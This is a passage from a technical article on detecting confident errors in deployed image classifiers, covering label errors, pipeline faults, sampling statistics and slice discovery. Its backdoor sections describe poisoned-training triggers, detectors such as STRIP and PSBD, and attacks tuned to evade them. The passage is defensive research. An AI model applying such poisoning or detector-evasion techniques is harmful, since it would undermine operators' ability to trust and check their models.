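| ImageNet validation | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sample) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the workers accepted four in five of the flagged labels, so the error was usually the network's. On ImageNet, more than half of the flagged labels were wrong, but a majority of workers agreed on the network's suggestion for only 1,428 of these 2,916 wrong labels. For the rest, they saw both classes or neither, or could not agree.

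Even a low rate of wrong labels can matter. The CIFAR-10 test set has 54 confirmed wrong labels, which could explain many of the 46 confident errors that Gogulapati's network made there.

Wrong labels can also hide real errors. If the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the test labels, a network can learn them, and its wrong outputs then count as right. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced these mistakes more often. On mislabeled ImageNet images, the large NASNet matched the original labels more often than the small ResNet-18 but matched the corrected labels less often.

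### Relabelling ImageNet

The 5.83% figure for ImageNet is a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged pictures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes. The seven annotators saw model suggestions on screen, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced some decisions. If so, the new labels somewhat favour the models.

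Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these labels to measure how many apparent errors are label errors. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all pictures, 28% of those on which one 50-layer network disagreed with it, and 61% of those on which all 66 classifiers in a group disagreed with it. Another 26% of this last set had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. The rates depend on which relabelling is used, and an earlier one gives 69% for the same set and 15.7% overall.

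When many separately trained networks all predict a class different from an image's label, the label is the first thing to check, before any shortcut the networks might share. In a small example, *Accelerating Vision Transformers on Brain Processing Unit* (2026), a paper on running networks on a specialised chip, reports several mislabelled ImageNet pictures that a vision transformer classified correctly. A compressed version of the network gave the same outputs.

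Wrong labels probably don't explain why confidence ranks errors so poorly on ImageNet-A. Guo had one annotator label a sample of the dataset without seeing the existing labels, and estimates that 10% of the existing labels are wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). Ordinary ImageNet has about the same rate of wrong labels, yet confidence ranks errors far better there.

### A permuted class list

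A network outputs a position in a list, and the surrounding program looks up the name. If an update adds a name at the start of the list, every class moves by one place and the program reports the wrong name for each. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network selects and $\pi$ the faulty lookup, so that the system reports $\pi(f(x))$. Its accuracy is

$$P\bigl(\pi(f(X)) = Y\bigr) = \sum_k P\bigl(f(X) = k,\; Y = \pi(k)\bigr)$$

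If an update leaves no class with its own name in the label lookup, every output that used to be right is now wrong. An old error becomes right only if the faulty name matches the true class. The network computes the logits and softmax values before the lookup, so the update doesn't change any confidence score.

In the earlier example of the camera in clear weather, such an update would make at least 7,840 of the 8,000 confident outputs wrong, compared with the expected 160, but a chart of the confidence scores would not change. Concept drift also leaves the scores unchanged, but a new labelling rule usually affects a few classes, while a faulty list can affect all of them as soon as somebody installs it.

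The ranking of outputs also reverses. The few outputs that are now right used to be errors, which mostly had low scores, and most of those now wrong used to be right. An AUROC of $A$ for failure detection therefore drops to roughly $1 - A$, so 0.85 would become less than 0.2. The lowest AUROC in the experiments on shift described earlier was 0.53, in the thickest fog.

A few labelled pictures are enough to reveal a fully permuted list of class names. If a classifier is normally right 92.4% of the time, the chance of it getting ten independent pictures all wrong is $0.076^{10}$, or less than one in a hundred billion. A list with only two names swapped is harder to spot, because the errors look like confusion between two animals. If "zebra" and "wildebeest" are swapped, the classifier outputs "wildebeest" for nearly all zebras and "zebra" for nearly all wildebeest, and swapping the names back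 restores the old error rate. Renaming the outputs cannot repair a shortcut, because a shortcut affects only some pictures of a class.

### Wrong colours and wrong pixel values

Faults in the steps that prepare an image for the network change the picture it receives, so they act like covariate shift that begins on the day of a software release. For example, some programs store a pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue and others in the reverse order. If a pipeline confuses the two orders, a brown animal turns bluish. Accuracy and confidence should both fall, by an amount that depends on how much the network relies on colour. Grey pixels have equal red, green and blue values, so the mistake cannot change a truly grey night-time picture. If daytime outputs got worse on the day of a release but grey night-time ones did not, the operator has good reason to check the colour order.

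Normalisation faults can raise confidence instead. Engineers usually rescale pixel values to the range 0 to 1, subtract an average and divide by a typical spread before the picture enters the network. If a pipeline skips the rescaling, the network receives values up to 255, far outside the range used in training. Hein and colleagues' proof suggests that confidence may then rise toward 1 while accuracy collapses. The opposite mistake, dividing by 255 twice, makes all pictures almost black. The network should then assign almost every picture to the same class, with nearly the same confidence.

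An engineer can check for any of these faults by running stored validation images through the deployed system and comparing the results with the original ones. A permuted label list changes only the names, while a colour or normalisation fault also changes the scores. Guo did a simpler version of this check on 31 public classifiers, comparing their measured accuracy with the published figures. All were within half a percentage point, which suggests that the preprocessing was correct.

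Published accounts of these faults in deployed classifiers are hard to find, perhaps because engineers quickly notice and fix faults that make accuracy collapse. The expected patterns follow from how the software works and still need confirmation from real incidents.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong output. The classifier's confidence in that output can be high because many tiny changes add up. Within one of the flat-sided regions of a ReLU network, the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If a typical weight is 0.1 and each value changes by 0.03 in the direction that favours the wrong class, the gap moves by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 9.2. If the right class started 2 ahead, the wrong class would end up 7.2 ahead, with a confidence of 0.999.

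Camera noise of the same size would typically move the gap by only about 0.17, because its changes point in random directions and mostly cancel. A real alteration can cross into other regions with different weights, so these figures are only a rough guide.

High confidence isn't a reliable sign of an adversarial image. An attacker who stops altering an image as soon as the classifier's output changes produces an error with low confidence and a small gap between the top two scores. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that such alterations are usually specific to each picture and may be too small for a camera to record. They are therefore a less likely explanation for errors in a classifier that receives pictures straight from its own camera than in one that accepts uploads.

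### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a classifier give a chosen output when a trigger is present, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular pair of glasses. Attackers often plant backdoors by altering training images. The attacker's trigger then works like the accidental shortcuts a classifier learns from unaltered data.

Validation on ordinary pictures does not reveal a backdoor. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues on handwritten digits, a network with a backdoor was 98.86% accurate on clean digits, slightly better than a clean network at 98.62%. When a small square appeared in the corner of the image, the backdoored network classified 99.86% of digits as "7".

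A backdoor tends to produce confident errors because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Suppose a zebra's features put the logit for "zebra" 4 above the logit for the attacker's class. A trigger that shifts this difference by 5 towards the attacker's class would change the output, but with a confidence of only 0.73. Training keeps increasing the shift, and a shift of 8 would raise confidence to 0.98.

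Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (2024), argue that an attack that alters few training images can succeed only if the network becomes very confident on them. In their CIFAR-10 test, once the attack worked on 85% of images containing the trigger, mean confidence was 0.95 on the altered training images and 0.92 on clean ones of the same class. Their theorem supports the argument only loosely, because it limits the attack's effect by the size of the change in loss on the altered images, whether the loss rises or falls.

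In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much a network's scores varied when they randomly switched off some of its units. For most attacks, the scores varied less on altered pictures than on clean ones. But they sometimes varied as much or more for WaNet, an attack that subtly warps pictures, and slightly more for Adaptive-Blend, which was designed to avoid detection. A difference of three points in mean confidence is also too small to identify individual pictures, so researchers have looked for signals that separate altered pictures from clean ones more clearly.

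### Blending pictures to test an output

STRIP relies on the fact that a typical trigger works on any picture. It blends the incoming picture with $N$ clean pictures chosen at random, runs the network on each blend and computes the average entropy of the class probabilities $y_{n,i}$:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. Probabilities of 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002 give an entropy of 0.15 bits, and three equal probabilities give 1.58 bits. Blending a clean image of a zebra with pictures of other animals spreads the probability more widely, so the entropy rises. If the zebra image carries a trigger that survives the blending, the network still predicts the attacker's class with high confidence, and the entropy stays near zero.

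The operator needs no triggered examples to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues measured the entropy of clean pictures, assumed it was normally distributed, and set the threshold so that about 1% of clean pictures should fall below it. They then tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures for each of five combinations of trigger and dataset. STRIP missed no triggered pictures in four combinations and 1.85% of them in the fifth, digits with a square as the trigger. The researchers write that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept misses below 1%, which does not fit the 1.85% result. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took about 6 milliseconds per picture, compared with just under 5 for classification.

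When triggers are rare, a false-alarm rate of 1% can make most flags wrong. If 20 of 10,000 pictures carry a trigger and STRIP catches them all, it also flags about 100 clean ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. If the network has no backdoor, every flag is a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues also claim that only a backdoor can produce constant outputs across the blends. That seems too strong, since a shortcut learned from untampered data could also keep the output constant if the network relied on it heavily enough. They acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work only on pictures from certain classes, because blending in pictures from other classes can disable the trigger.

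### Finding poisoned training data

PSBD looks for altered pictures in the training set, before anyone deploys the network. It uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units. Li and colleagues found that under strong dropout, clean pictures tend to lose their original class while pictures with a trigger mostly keep it. If $c$ is the class that the full network outputs, $P_c(x)$ its confidence, and $P_c^{(i)}(x)$ the probability of the same class in the $i$-th of $k$ runs with dropout, the score is

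$$\text{PSU}(x) = P_c(x) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

A clean picture whose confidence falls from 0.99 to an average of 0.30 scores 0.69, while a triggered picture whose confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.97 scores 0.02. Both start with the same confidence, so the test provides information that the original confidence score does not.

PSBD chooses the dropout rate without knowing which pictures are altered. It looks for a rate that changes about 80% of outputs on clean validation pictures and makes the whole training set differ most from those pictures. It then flags training pictures that score below the 25th percentile of the validation scores.

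The comparison of PSBD with STRIP covered seven attacks. Most of them altered 10% of the training images, but Adaptive-Blend altered only 1% or 2%.

| Dataset and attack | STRIP: altered pictures found | STRIP: clean pictures flagged | PSBD: altered pictures found | PSBD: clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets (visible patch) | 100% | 11.3% | 100% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5.0% | 10.1% | 100% | 11.6% |
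| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 1.4% | 6.9% | 98.2% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10, mean of seven | 68.9% | 10.7% | 99.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs, mean of seven | 61.4% | 9.9% | 95.5% | 19.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, mean of seven | 53.8% | 9.5% | 92.9% | 12.1% |

STRIP works well on visible patches but almost never finds the two attacks for which low uncertainty also failed to indicate altered pictures. PSBD finds nearly all altered pictures but also flags many clean ones. For Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, it would catch about 490 of 500 altered pictures along with about 9,100 clean ones. That may be acceptable to someone who can do without a fifth of the training set, but a flag is poor evidence that any one picture is malicious. Because of how its threshold works, PSBD would probably flag up to a quarter of a clean training set.

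DTInspector, Wang and colleagues' method, tests whole classes instead of single pictures. For each class it takes the 50 training pictures with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest. It computes a small patch that changes the network's output on the high-confidence pictures, then applies the same patch to the low-confidence ones. In a normal class, the patch changes the output on most of those too. In a class with a backdoor, many of the high-confidence pictures carry the trigger, and the easiest way to change their outputs is to cover the trigger. The same patch has little effect on the low-confidence pictures, which mostly have no trigger. A class where the patch transfers unusually badly is therefore suspect.

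DTInspector gave the right answer in 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset. It failed on photographs of faces with a trigger that covered the middle of the face, where a patch changes the network's output for any picture. A simpler test, which compared the confident and unconfident pictures directly without a patch, wrongly flagged two of four clean networks, while DTInspector flagged none.

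They also ran STRIP on training data. It flagged 163 pictures in a clean copy of CIFAR-10. After they altered 250 pictures, it flagged 160 of those and 65 clean ones.

### Attackers who know the test

All these methods detect a side effect of the backdoor, and an attacker who knows which one can try to remove it. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a network so that triggered pictures no longer kept low entropy when blended. The attack still worked on 99.95% of triggered pictures, and STRIP's threshold could no longer separate them from clean ones. However, an operator could notice the unusually high entropy of clean pictures, which was always above 3, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later described an attack that matches the entropy of triggered pictures to that of clean ones, so that a threshold cannot filter them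 out.

The newer methods have held up better so far. Li and colleagues trained networks to suppress the signal that PSBD measures, and PSBD still found at least 96.7% of altered pictures, with false-alarm rates between 11% and 16%. Wang and colleagues report that DTInspector continued to work against an attacker who lowered confidence on the altered pictures, as long as the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time. In both cases, as with STRIP in 2019, the defence's designers also designed the attack on it, so a more determined attacker may do better, and a network that passes one of these tests could still have a backdoor.

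## Testing labelled samples for errors that cluster at high confidence

Shortcuts, backdoors, wrong labels and some kinds of drift can produce errors with confidence as high as that of correct outputs. An operator can't find these errors from the scores alone, so labels are needed. A few hundred are enough for a first test of whether a confidence band has a higher error rate than it did in validation. If it does, the operator can then look for what the errors have in common.

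### Drawing and labelling the sample

The following procedure gives an error rate for each confidence band.

1. Take every output from a fixed period, such as the past month, and sort the outputs into the same confidence bands as the validation baseline.
2. Decide in advance how many pictures to label in each band, then draw them at random. Give the top band more than its share, because errors are rare there and a small sample may contain none.
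3. Have people label the pictures without seeing the model's output or its confidence.
4. Count the errors in each band and compare them with the number that the baseline predicts.
5. To estimate the error rate of all outputs, weight each band's error rate by its share of the outputs.

If band $h$ holds $N_h$ of the $N$ outputs, and reviewers find $e_h$ errors among the $n_h$ pictures they label, the estimate in the last step is

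$$\hat{e} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \cdot \frac{e_h}{n_h}$$

The table shows an example with 10,000 outputs and 600 labels.

| Confidence | Outputs | Labelled | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and above | 5,000 | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 0.80 to 0.97 | 3,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Below 0.80 | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The weighted error rate is 0.5 × 6% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 15.5%. Dividing all 79 errors by the 600 labels gives 13.2%, which is too low because two thirds of the labels went to the most reliable band.

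Reviewers who can see the model's output may just confirm it, as the experts in *SatoyamaCT* may have done when they approved confident outputs in bulk. Errors can also be missed if a second reviewer rechecks only the pictures on which the first reviewer and the model disagree. This can only lower the error count, because the second reviewer never sees the pictures that both got wrong. The second reviewer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the pictures on which they agree.

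Sorting by confidence can also reduce the number of labels needed to estimate overall accuracy. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* with CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text. They sorted its outputs into ten groups by predicted chance of being right and labelled the same share of each. On CIFAR-10, they needed about a tenth as many labels as with simple random sampling. On Dmlab Frames, they saved none, because the predictions hardly separated right outputs from wrong ones.

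Neyman allocation, a common refinement, gives more labels to bands where the results vary more. Each band's share is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $N_h$ is the number of outputs in the band and $p_h$ is their error rate. Because $p_h$ is unknown before labelling, analysts often estimate it from the confidence scores, which can leave too few labels for the top band. For a band at 0.999 confidence, the estimated error rate is 0.001, so the square root is 0.032. If 3% of the outputs are actually wrong, the square root should be 0.171, so the band gets about a fifth of the weight it should. Fogliato and colleagues saw this problem on the dataset Pascal VOC 2007, where the method assigned too few labels to outputs with confidence near 1. They also advise caution with such methods when the data may have shifted.

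*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) relies less on the scores because it adjusts the allocation as labels come in. In its tests on ImageNet outputs, split into ten equal-sized confidence bands, this helped most when labels were few. An operator who mainly wants to know about confident errors can instead label a fixed, generous number of samples from the top band.

### The test for independent outputs

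Let $q_i$ be the chance that output $i$ is wrong. Each output adds either 0 or 1 to the error count, with mean $q_i$ and variance $q_i(1 - q_i)$. If the outputs are independent, the variances add up, so the number of errors has

$$\text{mean} = \sum_i q_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_i q_i(1 - q_i)$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A count more than two or three standard deviations above the mean would be unusual if the $q_i$ were right.

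An operator can get $q_i$ from the model's confidence, as $1 - \hat{p}_i$, or from the validation error rate in the output's band. The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that the top band has 400 labelled outputs, all with a confidence of 0.98, that 24 of them are wrong, and that the validation error rate in this band was 5%.

| Source of $q$ | $q$ | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations | Chance of 24 or more errors |
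|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.02 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.7 | About 3 in a million |
| Validation baseline | 0.05 | 20 | 4.4 | 0.9 | About 1 in 5 |

If the scores are taken at face value, 24 errors is far more than expected, but it is about as many as the validation baseline predicts. The first comparison shows that the model is overconfident at 0.98, which the operator could already have learned from the validation data. The second shows no sign that the model has got worse since then.

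The baseline is itself an estimate. If it comes from $m$ validation outputs and the operator labels $n$ deployment outputs, the variance of the excess over the baseline is about

$$n\,r(1 - r)\left(1 + \frac{n}{m}\right)$$

where $r$ is the error rate. With 400 outputs in each set, the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 6.2. A count of 30 errors would then be 1.6 standard deviations above the baseline instead of 2.3, and no longer clearly unusual.

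A sample of 400 can also miss a moderate increase in the error rate. With a well-measured baseline of 5%, an alarm at two standard deviations requires 29 errors. The sample will almost always contain that many if the true error rate has doubled to 10%, but only about 60% of the time if it has risen to 7.5%.

Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. An operator who tests ten confidence bands every week runs 520 tests a year, and an alarm set at two standard deviations would go off more than a dozen times even if nothing changed. The operator can avoid most of these false alarms by using a stricter threshold for weekly checks and testing a fresh sample whenever a band exceeds it.

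### Frames from the same camera

Frames from one camera are not independent. Camera traps often take several pictures of the same animal, and a network that labels a white dog "cat" in one frame will probably do so in the next few, so ten such errors are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the effect. If the sample contains $m$ frames from each visit by an animal, and errors within a visit have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

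$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If the 400 outputs come from 40 visits with ten frames each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 400 frames carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. The standard deviation around the baseline rises from 4.4 to 10.2. Even the comparison with the scores at face value is much weaker, because 24 errors are now 2.4 rather than 5.7 standard deviations above the expected 8.

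The simplest remedy is to label one random frame from each visit and to compute the baseline in the same way. That doesn't remove all the dependence, because pictures from different visits to one camera still share a background, an angle and often the same few animals. The operator can allow for this by resampling whole cameras, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. List the cameras in the labelled sample. If there are 20, draw 20 from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some cameras appear more than once and others not at all.
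2. Take all the labelled outputs from the drawn cameras, counting a camera's outputs twice if it appears twice, and compute the number of errors and the number expected from the baseline.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the excess.

Suppose each of 20 cameras supplied 20 of the 400 outputs. If the 24 errors are spread randomly across the cameras, the interval runs from about 15 to 34 errors. If 19 of them come from one camera, the interval runs from about 2 to 60, because more than a third of the draws leave that camera out and contain only about five errors, while others include it two or three times. With an interval this wide, the sample gives little information about cameras in general, though the one bad camera needs a closer look.

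The interval is unreliable with only four or five cameras. If something such as a week of fog affects many cameras at once, the operator should also resample by date.

### Risk-coverage curves

The band test shows where errors occur but doesn't summarise how well a threshold would keep them out. Researchers use a risk-coverage curve for this. They sort the outputs from most to least confident and accept the first $k$ of $N$. Coverage is the share accepted, $k/N$, and selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

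$$R_k = \frac{\text{errors among the first } k}{k}$$

The risk-coverage curve plots $R_k$ against coverage. With a good confidence score, $R_k$ stays low until coverage is high. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of $R_k$ over all values of $k$, and lower is better. If several outputs have the same score, which is common at a rounded confidence of 1, their order is arbitrary, so Gogulapati averages the risk over all possible orders of the tied outputs.

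AURC mixes accuracy with ranking. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, notes that a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its scores separate right from wrong perfectly. With a perfect ranking and an error rate of $e$, the lowest possible value is

$$\text{AURC}^* = e + (1 - e)\ln(1 - e)$$

The minimum AURC is about 0.021 for a model with 20% errors and 0.001 for one with 5%. Excess AURC subtracts this minimum to measure the ranking alone, but the result still depends on the error rate. If the scores are random, selective risk equals the error rate $e$ at every coverage, so excess AURC is 0.179 for the first model and 0.049 for the second, although both rankings are equally useless.

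AURC also gives great weight to the most confident errors. An error at rank $i$ raises $R_k$ by $1/k$ for every $k$ from $i$ upward. Among 10,000 outputs, an error at the very top therefore adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a measure without this property. They divide the accepted errors by all $N$ outputs instead of by the $k$ accepted ones, and call the result generalised risk. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is the rate of silent failures averaged over all thresholds. It depends only on accuracy, $a$, and the AUROC for failure detection, $A$:

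$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - A)\,a(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

A model with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0084. One with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95 has 0.0095, so its better ranking doesn't quite make up for its extra errors.

The choice of measure affects which method looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were very confident. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the worse AURC was largely due to faults in the data.

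AUGRC can also miss a small group of confident errors, even though such a group could be the first sign of a shortcut. Moving ten errors from the middle to the very top of 10,000 outputs ranked by confidence adds about 0.0072 to AURC but only 0.0005 to AUGRC.

| Measure | What it reports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at one coverage | Error rate among accepted outputs at one threshold | Errors that matter at other thresholds |
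| AURC | Selective risk averaged over all coverages | Whether a high value comes from low accuracy, poor ranking or a few confident errors |
| Excess AURC | AURC minus the lowest value possible at that accuracy | The total number of errors, and the remaining effect of accuracy |
| AUGRC | Silent failures as a share of all outputs, averaged over thresholds | A small cluster of very confident errors |

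Liang and colleagues also report AURC over only the most confident outputs, since users in fields such as medicine often care more about low risk than high coverage. An operator can likewise calculate AURC for outputs above the acceptance threshold. Uncertainty intervals are also useful because a few images can determine the result. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC and uses bootstrap resampling to calculate 95% intervals for the differences between confidence scores.

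Like the AUROC, all these measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't show overconfidence. They can therefore supplement the comparison with the baseline but can't replace it.

### Searching for more errors of the same kind

A random sample may contain only 24 confident errors, too few to show a pattern. Search methods select further pictures to label that the model probably got wrong. These pictures can't go into the significance test, which requires a random sample, but they can supply more examples of a fault.

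Lakkaraju and colleagues search in two stages. First, they divide the confident outputs for the critical class into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. Then they decide which group to sample from next, using an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every attempt. The algorithm labels one picture from each group and after that picks the group with the highest value of roughly

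$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the share of errors found so far in group $i$, $n_i$ the number of pictures labelled from that group, and $n$ the total number labelled. The second term favours groups with few labels. After 40 labels, for example, a group with three errors in ten pictures has a value of 1.16, and one with no errors in two pictures has 1.92, so the next picture comes from the second group. The full method also deducts labelling costs and gives old results less weight as a group runs out of pictures.

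The researchers tested the method on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, training the model only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black. The search soon focused on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely sampled white cats, which the model had seen in training. It outperformed random sampling and three other simple strategies. However, the image results in the main text are for a decision tree, a much simpler model than a neural network. The search also used labels for 20% of the candidate pictures, which would mean 1,600 labels for a camera with 8,000 confident outputs.

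Bennette and colleagues use small alterations to the picture instead of groups. Their idea is that a confident output may rest on a fragile feature, so that an unusually small alteration changes it. The search has four steps:

1. For each picture, start from a heavily altered version that the model labels differently, and gradually reduce the alteration while the label stays different. This requires only the model's outputs.
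2. Measure the average change per pixel in the final version.
3. Fit a curve that gives the typical change for each level of confidence, and subtract this typical value from the measured one. The difference is the adversarial distance.
4. Label the pictures with the lowest adversarial distance first.

They built three datasets, each with a different cause of confident errors. Two were the cat and dog pictures and the greyscale faces described earlier. The switch to greyscale was the main reason accuracy on the faces fell from 98% to 81%. The third dataset was shoes and other footwear, on which they trained the network for 75 passes when 25 would have been enough. They ran each search 1,000 times, using a random set of 2,000 outputs with confidence above 0.65 each time, and labelled 50 pictures per run.

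The adversarial-distance search had the highest observed-to-expected ratio on all three datasets. On the cat and dog data, its ratio was four after 20 pictures and somewhat more than two after 50. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues did about as well as random sampling, with a ratio near 1 on the animals and footwear and nearly 2 on the faces.

This comparison puts the bandit search at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it uses many of its 50 labels to try each group once. Lakkaraju and colleagues also designed it to find as many errors as possible, including those that the scores predict. Still, 50 labels is closer to what most operators can afford. The falling ratio suggests that the adversarial-distance search is best for finding a first batch of errors. It needs many model runs per picture, but computing time usually costs less than a reviewer's time.

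### Slice discovery

Once an operator has enough errors, software can help to sort them into groups. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines a systematic failure as consistently poor performance on a coherent subset of the data, which it calls an error slice. A slice has an attribute in common, such as the angle of an X-ray. The attribute counts as the mark of a systematic failure if, within one true class, the error rate is much higher with it than without it:

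$$e(S_{y,\,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\,\neg\text{attr}})$$

Comparing pictures of the same class prevents a difficult class from looking like a fault.

The best-known method is *Domino* (2022). It uses a model like CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar numbers. It then clusters the pictures using these numbers, the labels and the classifier's outputs, so that errors of the same kind tend to fall into one cluster. Finally, it gives each cluster a caption. The pictures should not come from the training set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that a deep network classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly, which leaves few errors to cluster.

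Any method that searches many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. If 400 outputs contain 20 errors and an analyst divides them at random into 20 groups of 20, the groups will average one error each, but the chance that at least one group has three or more is about 85%. A proposed group therefore needs to be tested on pictures that were not used to find it.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) ran such a test on two ImageNet classifiers and six classes, including bananas and brooms. Domino proposed five groups per class, with captions from one of two language tools, BERT or OFA. Some captions, such as "a photo of setup by banana", made no sense or didn't refer to the class. These made up 61.6% of the captions with BERT and 33.3% with OFA. For each remaining group, the researchers collected 50 new web pictures that matched the caption and measured how often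 the classifier failed on them. The table also includes AdaVision, their own tool, in which a person guides the search.

| Source of the pictures | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Any photo of the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation pictures | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino groups, BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino groups, OFA captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision groups | 28.5% | 56.9% |

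Between a third and three fifths of Domino's proposals were unusable, and the researchers describe the failure rates of the rest as close to the baselines. For ViT-H/14, that seems to slightly understate the difference. Its ImageNet figure uses a looser definition of failure, and the model failed about six times as often on the Domino groups as on ordinary web photos of the class. For ResNet-50, the difference was much smaller. Some groups were coherent but did not explain the errors. The classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", so the caption was missing whatever caused the original errors.

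People also have trouble naming what the pictures in a group share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants groups from Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then measured the detector's accuracy on new pictures that matched each description. Participants were right more often with these groups than with random sets of errors. However, a description that fitted most of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be right than one that fitted few. Participants also often described the same group differently. A set of errors that all show dogs on grass may therefore look like evidence of a weakness even if the model does as well on most other pictures of dogs on grass as it does on pictures in general.

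More recent work has tried to make the groups easier to interpret, but the basic criticism remains. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, object that Domino's groups are regions in an embedding space and needn't match any concept people use. They add that the usual benchmarks contain simplified faults, such as birds shown against the wrong background, so good results on them may not carry over to deployment. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) instead uses attributes chosen in advance. This gives every group a clear meaning, but the method can't find a weakness tied to an attribute nobody listed. A camera-trap operator could start with camera, time of day, weather, species and coat colour.

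A person can also guide the search. In AdaVision, a user names a possible weakness, looks at new pictures that match it and marks the failures. The tool then retrieves more pictures like those failures, and the user refines the description. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for comparing errors with correct outputs, so that users can look for visual features that occur mainly among the errors. This comparison is useful even without special software, because a feature that is just as common among correct outputs doesn't explain the errors.

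AdaVision's groups have higher failure rates partly because the researchers chose the five groups with the most failures in each class. But they measured those rates on new pictures, and retraining provides further evidence that the groups were real. When the researchers trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 pictures, 20 from each group, its accuracy on other pictures from the same groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on 600 ordinary photos of the same classes raised that accuracy to only 82.5%.

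An operator can run the same kind of check on a small scale. Suppose the errors suggest that the model mislabels dogs with light coats. The operator writes down this hypothesis, then collects 40 new pictures of light-coated dogs and 40 of dark-coated ones, and has people label them without seeing the model's outputs. If the usual error rate for dogs is 5%, the model should make about two errors on each set. Twelve errors on the light-coated dogs would confirm the hypothesis. Four errors would not, because a group with the usual error rate would produce four or more about one time in seven.

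## What can be detected without labels

Because labels are scarce, researchers have developed methods to judge a classifier from its unlabelled outputs. Some detect changes in the confidence scores, some estimate accuracy, and some pick out individual outputs that are probably wrong. Several work well under ordinary covariate shift. High-confidence errors are the hardest case because a method that uses only the confidence scores cannot distinguish a wrong output at 0.98 from a correct one with the same score.

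### Comparing batches of scores

A single confidence score is weak evidence that a picture is unfamiliar. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert tested five ImageNet networks on 7,913 photographs of animals from classes absent from the training data. Depending on the network, an ordinary ImageNet picture scored higher than a picture of a new animal only 54% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An existing method that adjusts the picture and rescales the logits raised these figures by at most 7 percentage points, even with settings chosen to work best on the new animals.

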